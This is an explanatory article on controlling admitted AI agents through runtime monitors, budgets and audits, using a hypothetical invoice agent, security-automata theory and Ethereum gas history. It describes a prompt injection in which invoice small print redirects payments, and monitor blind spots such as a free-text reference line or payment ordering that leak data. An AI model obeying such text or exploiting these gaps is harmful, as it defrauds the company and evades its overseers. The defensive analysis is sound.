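# Runtime monitoring, resource budgets and output auditing for AI agents that have passed admission checks

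## What an admission check settles and what it leaves open

Runtime monitoring, resource budgets and output auditing are ways to control an AI agent after it has passed an admission check. An admission check is any scan, test, review or certification used to decide whether an agent, or an add-on for one, may run. An admitted agent is one that has passed this check and now runs with real permissions. A monitor tracks the agent's actions as they happen, a budget caps what the agent may spend or consume, and an audit examines what the agent produced.

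An agent is a language model plus the software around it, called the harness. The model on its own only produces text. The harness sends the model its instructions and a description of the available tools, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call (a structured request to run a command, open a file or use an outside service), the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes the harness as doing this within the permissions the user has granted. Strictly speaking, "agent" now mostly refers to systems in which the model chooses the actions and their order. If a programmer fixes the sequence in advance, the system is usually called a "workflow". Many real systems combine the two.

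An agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. An approval that names only the model therefore covers rather little. The paper also distinguishes the sandbox, which limits the files, networks and processes the agent can reach, from the permission model, which decides which actions within those limits need someone's consent. Product descriptions tend to merge the two, but an agent can do damage inside an intact sandbox, for instance by deleting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to use.

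An imaginary invoice agent at a mid-sized company can read only one folder, which holds incoming invoices, purchase orders and a list of suppliers' bank accounts. It can write one reconciliation report and request payments from one payment service. It has no e-mail, browser or command line. The harness fixes the order of the steps, while the model decides which invoice matches which order, whom to pay and how much. Requests above €2,000 need a clerk's approval. Smaller ones go through automatically, with no limit on how many the agent can make in a day.

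### Forms of admission, and what an approval asserts

The company checked this agent in the usual ways, and it passed every check. A static check, which reads code, text or configuration without running it, confirmed that the agent had only its three tools and that every route to a large payment went through the clerk. A test suite of sixty sample invoices included duplicates, wrong totals and an unknown supplier. The last check was a sandbox run, a trial in an isolated environment, with a copy of last month's folder and a dummy payment service.

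*SkillSentry* (2026) describes a sandbox check for skills, the bundles of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain new abilities. Suspicious code alone is weak evidence because it may never execute, so the check runs the agent in a decoy environment. It compares matched runs with and without the skill, since the agent might have behaved suspiciously anyway.

Some marketplaces and companies also rely on a publisher's signature. A signature ties a package to whoever holds the signing key and reveals later tampering, but it does not show whether the package is harmless. Similarly, *SkillLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark of skill security, notes that a matching hash (a short fingerprint of a file's bytes) identifies the code that ran, but that only a check of the outcome can establish harm.

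Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that specifies the actions an agent may take, the subject areas it may reason about, the safety properties it must keep, the regulations that bind it and its degree of independence. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved. If it passes between 80% and 95%, a person must decide, and below 80% the gate blocks deployment. The signature covers one combination of agent code, model version and rulebook version, so a change to any of them voids the certificate. The scheme is still mostly a design. It also requires the tests to cover 95% of the applicable regulation, but the best of the four test-generation methods in the pilot covered 48% of a 125-item checklist.

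### Why an approved agent can still misbehave

Sometimes the check never exercised the behaviour. If none of the sixty sample invoices was a credit note, nobody would have learned that the invoice agent pays credit notes as if they were bills. To measure how much a test suite can miss, Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as wrong thresholds and missing rules, and ran suites generated by four methods of their own. On average the suites caught between 40% and 57% of the faults, depending on the method, even though they were written for the agents' own industries. The pilot was small and a language model judged the results, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

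Something may also have changed after the approval. An approval usually records one file or one command, but the run reads many other files. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the histories of 20 public code repositories and counted 542 commits (saved changes) that altered a file the approved task reads. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so checking its fingerprint would not have revealed the change. These commits were part of ordinary development, with no attacker involved. Hossen chose repositories whose tasks hand work to other files, so the percentage is not an estimate for software in general. In the invoice agent's case, a colleague might edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts, and the agent would then send money to a different account even though its code, model and tools were exactly as approved.

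An agent's permissions can also change after its review, when it gains a tool or wider credentials or loses an approval step. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call this "agentic authority drift". Their comparison tool correctly classified all 33 such changes they planted in agents' declared configurations. An undeclared change would not appear in those configurations.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the check at every update. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) tested a pipeline that does this for skills. It caught 92.5% of malicious updates but sent legitimate restructurings to manual review. An approval can also become outdated without any software update. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) addresses payments whose supporting facts, policy or authority change between approval and execution. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, its system identified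 15 approvals that were no longer justified. It held 14 of the actions before dispatch and compensated for one that had already gone out. The system it outperformed was designed never to recheck anything, so the replay shows that the mechanism works but not how often it is needed.

The last source of trouble is input that exists only at run time. For example, a supplier's invoice might say in small print that the supplier's bank details have changed and that all open balances should be paid to a new account. The model may treat that line as an instruction, a failure known as prompt injection. A larger test suite might have included similar invoices, but not this one, because the fraudster had not written it yet. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) makes the point that the same deployment can comply with data-protection law in one conversation and break it in the next, with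 no change in code, prompt or model weights.

### Monitors, budgets and audits

| Control | What it observes | When it acts | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Each action the agent attempts, often together with the earlier ones | As the action occurs, or just before it takes effect | The action itself, if the harness waits for the verdict; otherwise only what follows |
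| Resource budget | A running total of tokens, money, time, calls or risky actions | When the next operation would exceed the cap | Anything beyond the cap, and nothing below it |
| Output audit | Finished work, or the record of a whole run | Before release, or afterwards | The release of bad work, or a repetition; never an action already taken |

A monitor applies a policy, which is a set of explicit rules about actions or sequences of actions. A rule may depend on the tool call alone or on the trace, the ordered record of what the agent has done in this run. It may also depend on a sensitivity label, a mark that stays with data when it is copied, so text copied from an outside invoice still counts as outside text.

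*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes runtime verification, which observes a run and analyses its trace, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. Both are called monitoring, but a monitor that cannot hold a payment can only report it.

A budget is enforced outside the agent, so the agent cannot persuade its way past the cap. Each operation is counted against the cap as it happens, which is called metering. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that administer cloud systems, gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, model tokens and money. An audit comes last and can draw on the most evidence, because it covers the whole run. However, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that analysis after the task has ended cannot prevent harm during it.

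In the example of the invoice with the small print, a monitor that allows payments only to accounts on an independently confirmed list holds the first request. A budget of €5,000 a day allows losses of up to €5,000 a day. A weekly audit may find the loss after six days. The detection delay is the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone who can respond. Each control also misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones, so both its detection rate (the share of harmful cases it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) matter.

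People who ask for "stricter" oversight often don't say which of several settings they want to change. One is coverage, the number of routes to an action that a monitor can see. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven points at which outside software could stop an agent, including when it forms a plan and when it calls a tool. The tool call is available in every harness, but few expose the planning stage. Another setting is how many of the visible actions need review. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the agent can read without approval even on live systems, but a person must approve changes there, and the design blocks deletions outright. For the invoice agent, stricter could mean requiring a clerk's approval from €200 instead of €2,000, a lower daily cap or a nightly audit. These settings are independent, so a nightly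 audit does nothing about a payment route that leaves no trace, and a low cap on payments does not protect the report.

### The case for admission as the main gate

Many practitioners would put most of the effort before deployment. The industry group NHIMG argues in *Should organisations treat agent runtime monitoring as enough?* that monitoring detects misuse but cannot undo a policy that grants too much, so policy checks before execution should be the main control and monitoring the backup. Tuan and Sanyal object that monitoring after deployment intervenes only after harm. That is true of a monitor that only reports, but not of one that can hold a call, and their own framework includes a runtime monitor that can pause the agent. NHIMG's point about excess privilege is harder to answer, since an invoice agent without a browser needs no rule about browsing.

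*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for checking early. Its tool extracts a workflow from code written in any of four common agent frameworks and turns it into a graph, with steps as nodes and permitted transitions as edges. It then runs six structural checks, including whether the workflow can reach its end, whether any step leads nowhere and whether a human approval step exists. A variant of the last check fits the invoice agent well. It deletes every human step from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the large-payment step, some route allows a large payment without human approval, and the tool prints that route.

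Agentproof also checks rules about order, such as "after drafting an e-mail, a human review must follow". It converts each rule into a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events arrive, and explores every reachable combination of workflow step and automaton state. In one workflow, this search found a missing review that ten random simulated runs had not detected. The main argument for static verification is that it covers every path in the graph, including those nobody has triggered yet, while a runtime tool checks only the paths that a run takes. It also adds no delay to the running agent, and checking a graph of 5,000 steps takes about a tenth of a second.

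The evidence is weaker than the argument. Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 test workflows themselves and put defects in them, so, as they acknowledge, we can't infer anything about real systems from the five with structural faults or the ten without a human step. In one framework, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so a step called human_review that involves no person would presumably pass. The order rules also have a gap. Under the paper's definition, the rule that approval must follow a deployment is broken only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a single deployment that is never approved passes.

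Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger test in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*. From 861 problem reports across 13 frameworks, they collected 135 real faulty workflows with their fixes. Their analyser, APSIS, found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It then found 36 unknown bugs in real workflows. Roughly three quarters of the bugs they studied depend on how individual steps behave, which APSIS records as labels and a check of the graph's shape alone would miss. But the study counted a defect as a workflow bug only if static analysis could in principle detect it, so the 84% does not cover everything that goes wrong with an agent.

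All of this also requires a graph fixed in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that 15 of its 38 studies verify before execution and that most of those need a complete workflow specified beforehand. An agent that plans as it goes has no such graph to check. Even for a fixed workflow, Xavier and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the model's output, and it lapses if the graph changes during a run. They call static and runtime checks complementary. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly argues that runtime assurance is necessary but does not replace the evidence gathered before release.

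Chen and colleagues describe a research workflow in which an analysis step handed its work to a verification step, which always handed it back. A single run that should have cost less than $50 accumulated a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. A static check finds the missing exit before the run starts. A spending cap would also have limited the bill, though the run would still have produced nothing. If the loop had a proper exit but the model never took it, the graph would be sound and the check would pass, so only a control that acts during the run could stop the spending.

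## 1972 to 2009: what a monitor of a running program can enforce

Controls that act during a run are much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified work on the same computers. The users did not all hold the same clearance, and many wrote their own programs. A hostile user would already have legitimate access, much as an admitted agent does. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out a specialist panel's recommendations for countering this threat.

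The panel did not think testing could show that a system was secure. "Tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. A failed attempt would have proved little, because the team might have lacked skill. Likewise, a sandbox run that finds nothing wrong proves little.

### The reference monitor

The panel built its plan around the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The invoice agent's row would have "read" under the invoice folder, "write" under the report, "request" under the payment service and nothing elsewhere.

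Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, sets three requirements for the hardware and software that check a program's accesses. They must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checks can switch them off. The system must invoke them on every access. Any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. They must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether they work correctly in all cases. Anderson takes "small enough" to mean that they can be proved correct.

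GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for tasks such as input and output the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had repeatedly broken into it. The panel therefore wanted to gather the security functions into a small "kernel" and leave the rest of the operating system outside it.

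In an agent system, the natural place for the check is the harness, because the model can act only through it. The requirements then become practical questions, such as whether the agent can edit the file that holds the policy, or whether a script started by one tool opens network connections that bypass the harness. A second language model that reviews the first one's actions doesn't meet the third requirement, even if it performs well in tests, because nobody can analyse it completely.

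### Safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a running program takes and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. This class of monitors includes firewalls and reference monitors, but not tools that read a program's code to work out what it might do later.

Schneider defines a policy as a yes-or-no condition on the whole set of runs that a program could produce. He then narrows down the policies that a monitor can enforce:

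1. The monitor sees only one run. The policy must therefore reduce to a test *p* of single runs, so that a program satisfies the policy exactly when *p* is true of every run it can produce.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. If *p* is false of the steps so far, the monitor must stop the program even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before it reaches them. So if *p* is false of a finite run, it must also be false of every continuation of that run.
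3. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. So if *p* is false of a run, even an endless one, it must already be false of the first *i* steps, for some number *i*.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. This technical term has little to do with danger. For example, "the report never contains the letter q" is a safety property, because the first q violates it and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation.

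"Every invoice is eventually processed" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property, which requires that some "good thing" happens at some point. Even if invoice 17 has been waiting for a year, the agent could still process it tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation, and a monitor never reaches a point at which it must step in.

A deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the agent must process each invoice within 50 tool calls of opening it, a finite record is enough to show a violation. But a monitor that can only halt the agent enforces this rule by stopping the agent before the 51st call, leaving the invoice unprocessed. Schneider describes the same weakness in a rule for online sellers. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

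A monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation shows up in a finite record, but the monitor cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. In this sense, a monitor can enforce a limit of 50 tool calls on the invoice agent but not a limit of 30 days.

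### A security automaton and two runs

Schneider specifies safety properties with security automata, which resemble the automata that Agentproof builds from its order rules. His first example forbids a program from sending a message after it reads a file. For the invoice agent, the rule might be "no network send after reading a confidential file". Suppose the company has since given the agent a tool for messaging suppliers and marked the list of bank accounts as confidential.

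The automaton has two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in "clean". In "clean", reading a confidential file moves the automaton to "exposed", and any other action leaves the state unchanged. In "exposed", a network send has no transition, and any other action leaves the state unchanged. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the agent and checks it before each action. If the action has a transition from the current state, the monitor allows the action and updates the state. Otherwise, it stops the run.

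In one run, the agent opens invoice 17, notices that the order number is missing and messages the supplier to ask for it. It then reads the bank-account list, requests the payment and writes a line in the report. The automaton is still in "clean" when the message goes out. Reading the list moves it to "exposed". The payment request and the report are both allowed in that state, provided the rule doesn't count a payment request as a network send, so the run finishes normally.

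In another run, the agent opens invoice 18, reads the bank-account list, and then tries to ask the supplier for a missing order number. The automaton is now in the "exposed" state, which has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the run before the message leaves. The message may have been as harmless as the one about invoice 17, but the automaton records only that the agent read a confidential file, not whether the message contains anything from it.

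This strictness follows from the theory. The company wants to keep confidential information from reaching outsiders, which is a question of information flow. Whether information flows from a file to a message depends partly on what the agent would have written if the file had contained something else, and a single run doesn't show that. A ban on such flows therefore fails the first of Schneider's conditions. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that guarantees there is no leak, so it will stop some innocent runs.

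An automaton may also keep its state in variables such as counters and lists. For example, a daily spending cap is a security automaton whose state is the total spent so far that day. Several automata can run side by side to enforce all of their rules, so a company can write ten short rules instead of one long one and place each where the relevant actions occur.

### Monitors that edit

Stopping the whole run is a drastic response to one bad action. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor that takes in the actions a program attempts and passes on a possibly different sequence. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do all three.

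Ligatti and colleagues judge such monitors by soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if it passes on only sequences of actions that obey the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that suppresses every action never lets a forbidden one through.

Schneider had considered monitors that report a blocked action to the program so that it can try something else. He concluded that they can enforce no more policies than monitors that end the run. They correspond to a harness that returns "request refused" to the model and lets it continue, which is less disruptive than stopping it. An edit automaton can enforce more policies because it can hold actions back until it has more information.

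Suppose a rule says the report may list an invoice as paid only if the agent also requests the payment in the same run, and the agent tends to write the report line first. The run then breaks the rule, although the next action may fix this, so a monitor that can only halt the run must forbid this order. An edit automaton can hold back the report line until the agent requests the payment, then release both actions. If the run ends without a request, the line never reaches the report.

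An insertion automaton can add a required action that the agent has forgotten. If the agent locks an invoice while working on it and must unlock it within ten steps, the automaton can insert the missing unlock when the limit arrives. But it must be able to perform the action it inserts. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to produce a secret key or a password, and it likewise cannot supply a clerk's approval.

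How much this adds depends on what a monitor may do to a run that obeys the rule. Under "precise" enforcement, the monitor must pass on each action of such a run before it considers the next. Under "effective" enforcement, it may delay or reorder actions as long as the result is equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues consider precise enforcement the right standard for programs that need an action's result before they can continue. Agents often need such results. The harness can hold back a report line and still acknowledge it, but it can't hold back a database query and still give the model the answer.

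The 2003 analysis covers only runs that end. For such runs, an edit automaton could in principle enforce any rule that a computer can check against a complete record of the run. It would hold back every action until the run ended, then release them all if the run had obeyed the rule. Few real programs would work under this scheme, because they would be waiting for the results of actions that had been held back.

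Later work, up to 2009, showed that edit automata can enforce a large class of rules on endless runs, called infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which the run so far is acceptable. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties. "Every invoice is eventually processed" falls outside it if new invoices can keep arriving before the agent has cleared the old ones, because the agent might eventually process every invoice without ever clearing the backlog.

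### Why a check before the run cannot decide everything

For most interesting rules, no admission check can determine correctly for every program whether any run could break the rule. If one could, runtime monitoring would be unnecessary. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can determine correctly for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does.

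Fred Cohen made a related argument in the 1980s that no computer virus detector can be perfect. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector declares it harmless, so either verdict would be wrong.

The same argument applies to forbidden actions. Any program that makes no payments can be extended with a payment to an unlisted account as its last step. The extended program makes that payment if and only if the original program finishes. A checker that could always predict forbidden payments could therefore always predict whether a program finishes, which is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

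These results rule out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about a great many. It can also reject some good programs to avoid admitting bad ones. For example, it could make sure that programs finish by admitting only those that finish within 100 steps. The workflow checker of Xavier and colleagues avoids the problem differently, by searching a graph with finitely many steps and leaving out most of what happens inside each step.

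### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting compared

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) places three kinds of enforcement in one mathematical framework. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs and always finishes with an answer. The paper includes trial runs of limited length in this category, so a sandbox run counts as static analysis here. Monitoring watches the running program and intervenes. Rewriting changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule. If the program already obeyed the rule, the rewritten version must be equivalent to the original. The table gives one rule from each part of the paper's classification.

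| Rule for an arbitrary program | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| It finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

"Yes" means the method can enforce the rule without rejecting or changing programs that obey it. The last "no" under rewriting holds if two programs count as equivalent when they finish on the same inputs.

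A monitor can enforce the boot-sector rule even in cases that static analysis cannot decide. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever write to the boot sector amounts to solving the halting problem. A monitor avoids this prediction by letting the program run and intervening just before any such write. This enforces the rule on the current run, though it may not reveal whether the program would have broken the rule on some other input.

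Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, those for which some procedure always finishes with a correct yes or no. Monitors can enforce at most the "co-recursively enumerable" policies, those for which some procedure always finishes when a program violates the policy but may run forever when the program complies. Every decidable policy is also co-recursively enumerable, so a monitor can in principle enforce any policy that static analysis can, by running the same analysis when the program loads.

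The comparison is about which rules each method can enforce exactly, and it assumes that both have the same information. If the static check can read the source code while the monitor sees only a stripped-down version of the program, each may be able to enforce rules that the other can't. This is often the case with agents, where a scanner reads a skill's scripts line by line but a monitor in the harness may see only the resulting tool calls. Monitoring also isn't always the better choice, even when it can enforce more rules. Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor may discover a violation late and have to undo a half-finished computation.

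Rewriting succeeds with the secret file by changing the program so that every directory listing leaves the file out. A monitor would instead have to detect whether the program had reacted to the file, by comparing the actual run with one in which the file was missing. A harness can do something similar to rewriting for an agent by removing a confidential supplier from the folder listing before the model receives it.

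Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier theory. The class of rules Schneider described, even with the added condition that a computer can carry out the monitor's test, contains rules that no real monitor can enforce. Some of them forbid the monitor's own response. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that programs must never terminate.

A monitor can also detect a violation too late to prevent it. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor can detect that the announcement was false, but by then two programs hold the resource. A company with two invoice agents would have the same problem if one agent announced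 that it was done with an invoice and the harness gave the invoice to the other, while the first agent still had a valid payment authorisation that nobody could revoke. Hamlen and colleagues therefore count a policy as enforceable by monitoring only if it lies within the monitors' upper bound and rewriting can also enforce it.

### Unobserved actions and other runs

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant action. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons enforcement can fail. The mechanism may lack the computing power to work out what the observed actions imply, in which case a stronger one might succeed. Enforcement can also fail because the decisive action is never observed, and then no mechanism that relies on those observations can enforce the policy.

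Schneider gives a more practical warning that the rule against sending after reading works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending, some of which may be buried deep in the system. The invoice agent has at least one that is easy to overlook, the payment request, which goes to an outside service. If the request has a free-text reference line, the agent could copy another supplier's account number into it. The first run above passed only because the rule did not count payment requests as sends. If the company counts them, the monitor will stop nearly every payment, because nearly all of them follow a look at the bank-account list. The company would do better to restrict the reference line to an invoice number.

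Even if a monitor observes everything the agent does in a run, some leaks cannot be detected from a single run. Suppose the agent can read a confidential note on whether the company is short of cash, and pays the largest supplier last if the company is short and first otherwise. Both orders are permitted and every payment is correct, so a monitor that checks each run separately finds no violation. But a supplier who knows the pattern can tell from the order of payments whether the company is short of cash.

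## 1994 to 2016: limits on what visiting code may consume

Limits on what a program may consume became important in the 1990s, when companies began designing networks whose computers would run programs sent by strangers.

The first commercial system of this kind was Telescript, from the software company General Magic. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes "mobile agents", programs that travel from a user's device to a server, work there and move on. An agent might buy theatre seats at a ticket seller's computer, then move to a florist's and order roses for the same evening. These agents were conventional programs with no language model. According to *Mobile agent security and Telescript* (Tardo and Valente, 1996), General Magic's ultimate goal was to host arbitrary programs safely, including ones nobody had seen before.

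A host that runs visiting agents couldn't rely on an admission check. In *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) point out that the host has to run code that outsiders wrote and its own staff never reviewed. They warn that a visiting agent could use up the host's computing resources, on purpose or through a programming error.

### Telescript's permits

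Every Telescript agent had a permit. *Safety in Telescript* (Valente, 1994) explains that the permit set a maximum lifetime, a maximum size and an allowance, which was the most the agent could spend overall, measured in "teleclicks". The engine (the program that ran the agents) immediately destroyed any agent that exceeded one of these limits. The permit also determined which instructions the agent could use, such as the one for copying itself. According to White, if an agent tried to use an instruction its permit didn't allow, the engine refused the instruction but did not destroy the agent. An agent could read its permit but not enlarge it.

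The agent's owner, the "place" the agent was visiting and the operator of that part of the network could each impose a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. Valente gives the example of a place that lets a visitor consume no more than 100 teleclicks. An agent with an allowance of 500 could use only a fifth of it there. When the agent left, that restriction lapsed and the next place's restriction applied.

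White required an agent to share its allowance with the agents it created. If each copy had received a fresh allowance, an agent that kept copying itself could have consumed any amount while every copy stayed within its limit. An agent could also impose a temporary permit on itself. If it violated that permit, the engine notified it instead of destroying it, so a programmer could let the agent recover from a bug before it hit the real limit.

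### Totals, rates and untrusted hosts

Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998) argue in *D'Agents* that a host needs limits on access, on total consumption and on consumption per unit of time. D'Agents, their research system at Dartmouth College, capped an agent's total processor time, its elapsed time, its moves between machines and the number of agents it created. An agent started with a small allowance and had to request more. Caps on totals like these can miss an agent that consumes a resource too quickly while staying within its total.

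But the system did not limit how fast an agent could use a resource. An agent with ten minutes of processor time could take the whole processor for ten minutes, leaving none for the other agents on the machine. It could also severely slow the disk by reading from random places in a file it was allowed to read. Gray and colleagues wrote that preventing this efficiently would require more support from the operating system.

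An agent carried the record of its resource use from machine to machine, so a dishonest machine could alter it. Telescript relied on all machines being trustworthy. D'Agents relied on the record only among machines under one administrator, and its designers planned to use electronic cash everywhere else. An owner would give the agent a fixed sum, and the agent would pay each machine it used and share the remaining money with any agents it created. The machines would have to trust only the bank. Gray and colleagues knew of little work to implement this idea, and by then General Magic had withdrawn Telescript from the market.

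Charging agents for the processor time they use also creates a new way to attack them. Jansen and Karygiannis note that one agent can flood another with messages and make it pay for handling them.

Hosts had trouble even measuring consumption in Java, the popular language for such systems. Many visiting programs could run side by side in one Java system, which did not record how much memory, processor time or network capacity each thread used. In *Resource Control for Java Database Extensions*, Czajkowski, Mayr and colleagues applied an add-on called JRes to functions that users install in a shared database. JRes monitored what the functions consumed and enforced limits, so that one user's function could not take the resources another's needed.

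*Using Bytecode Instruction Counting as Portable CPU Consumption Metric* (Binder and Hulaas, 2006) proposed measuring processor use by counting bytecode instructions, the simple steps that a Java system executes. This count depends much less on the machine's speed than processor time does. Binder also describes getting the count by rewriting programs, including Java's own libraries, before they run. This works on any standard Java system but slows the programs down. A plain count also treats all instructions alike, though one may take far longer than another.

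### Gas

Ethereum, a public blockchain launched in 2015, gives each instruction its own price. Users store small programs, called contracts, on the blockchain, and anyone can run one by sending a transaction. Every node, a computer that checks the chain, repeats the run to confirm the result, so without a limit a single endless loop would tie up the whole network.

Ethereum measures the resources a run uses in units called gas. Before the run, the sender sets a gas limit and offers a price per unit in ether, Ethereum's currency. The node subtracts the gas for each instruction from the limit as it executes. If the run finishes, the sender pays only for the gas used. If the next instruction needs more gas than remains, the node halts the run and reverses every change it made, but the sender still pays for the full limit. The nodes have already done the work by then, and if failed runs were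 free, an attacker could keep the network busy without paying.

Suppose a contract stores a count of visitors, and each transaction reads the count, adds one and writes it back. The table uses mid-2016 prices and leaves out a few units charged for moving values around.

| Step | Price in gas | Left from a limit of 30,000 | Left from a limit of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the transaction | 21,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
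| Read the stored count | 50 | 8,950 | 2,950 |
| Add one | 3 | 8,947 | 2,947 |
| Write the new count | 5,000 | 3,947 | Not enough, so the run halts |

With the higher limit, the run succeeds, the count goes up by one, and the sender pays for 26,053 units. With the lower limit, the run fails and the count stays the same, but the sender still pays for 24,000 units. At 20 billionths of an ether per unit, the successful run costs about 0.00052 ether and the failed one 0.00048.

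The reversal covers only what Ethereum stores. A Telescript host that destroyed an agent partway through its task would still have had to cancel the agent's theatre tickets separately, and an AI agent's harness can't recall a sent e-mail by deleting the agent's working files.

### Why a limit guarantees an end

A node can use gas to stop any program from running forever, without first determining whether the program would finish by itself. No checker can determine that for every program. Every instruction that lets a run continue uses at least one unit of gas, so a run with a limit of *G* units ends after at most about *G* instructions.

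An endless loop on Ethereum can consist of three instructions. One marks the place to jump to (1 unit of gas), one supplies its address (3 units) and one jumps there (8 units), which makes 12 units a round. A transaction with a limit of 100,000 units has 79,000 left after the starting charge, so the node halts the loop after 6,583 full rounds.

This is consistent with Turing's proof, which concerns runs of unlimited length. A node can find out whether a program finishes within *G* steps by running it for *G* steps. But the node also halts useful programs that needed slightly more gas, since it can't distinguish them from endless loops. Bitcoin's designers avoided this problem by leaving loops out of its scripting language, which rules out many useful programs.

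Ethereum uses a gas limit because its nodes must agree on the result of each run, and a gas limit stops a program at the same instruction on every machine. A time limit, like Telescript's maximum lifetime, would also guarantee that the program ends, but a limit of one second would stop it at different points on fast and slow machines.

### The attacks of 2016 and EIP-150

Gas also limits the work in each block, the batch of transactions that nodes process together, because the transactions in a block may not use more than a fixed total of gas. This limits the real work only if the gas charged for each instruction reflects the work nodes do to run it. In September 2016, attackers exploited instructions whose gas charges were far too low.

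*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) explains the weakness and the repair. Some instructions read Ethereum's stored data, which often requires a slow read from disk. One of them, EXTCODESIZE, returns the length of another contract's code. It cost 20 units of gas, as much as four multiplications, so a million units could pay for up to 50,000 lookups. The attackers slowed the network by filling transactions with these cheap reads. They paid for all their gas and stayed within every limit, so the metering worked as designed but did not protect the nodes.

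EIP-150 raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 units, so a million units now paid for at most 1,428 lookups. The price of SLOAD, which reads a contract's own stored data and is the second step in the table, rose from 50 to 200. The visitor count cost only 150 units more, an increase of about 0.6%, while a program that did little except read stored data cost up to four times as much. The instruction a contract uses to delete itself had been free and now cost 5,000. Buterin based the new prices on a target of 8 megabytes of data for a node to read per block. He wrote that faster software could also help, but that these reads would remain the easiest known way to slow the network.

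Raising the gas cost of an operation can break programs that rely on the old cost. When a contract calls another contract, it passes on some of its gas. Many contracts set this amount to their remaining gas minus 40, because a call cost 40 units. At the new cost of 700, the amount passed on plus the cost of the call would have exceeded the gas they had left, and their calls would have failed. EIP-150 therefore required nodes to pass on as much gas as the rules allowed instead of returning an error.

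It also required a calling contract to keep at least one sixty-fourth of its remaining gas. If 64,000 units remain after the charge for the call, the called contract can receive at most 63,000. Previously, the only limit on depth was a fixed maximum of about 1,024 nested calls, and an attacker could start a contract so near that maximum that its own next call failed. Under the new rule, the gas shrinks at each level and runs out at a depth of about 340.

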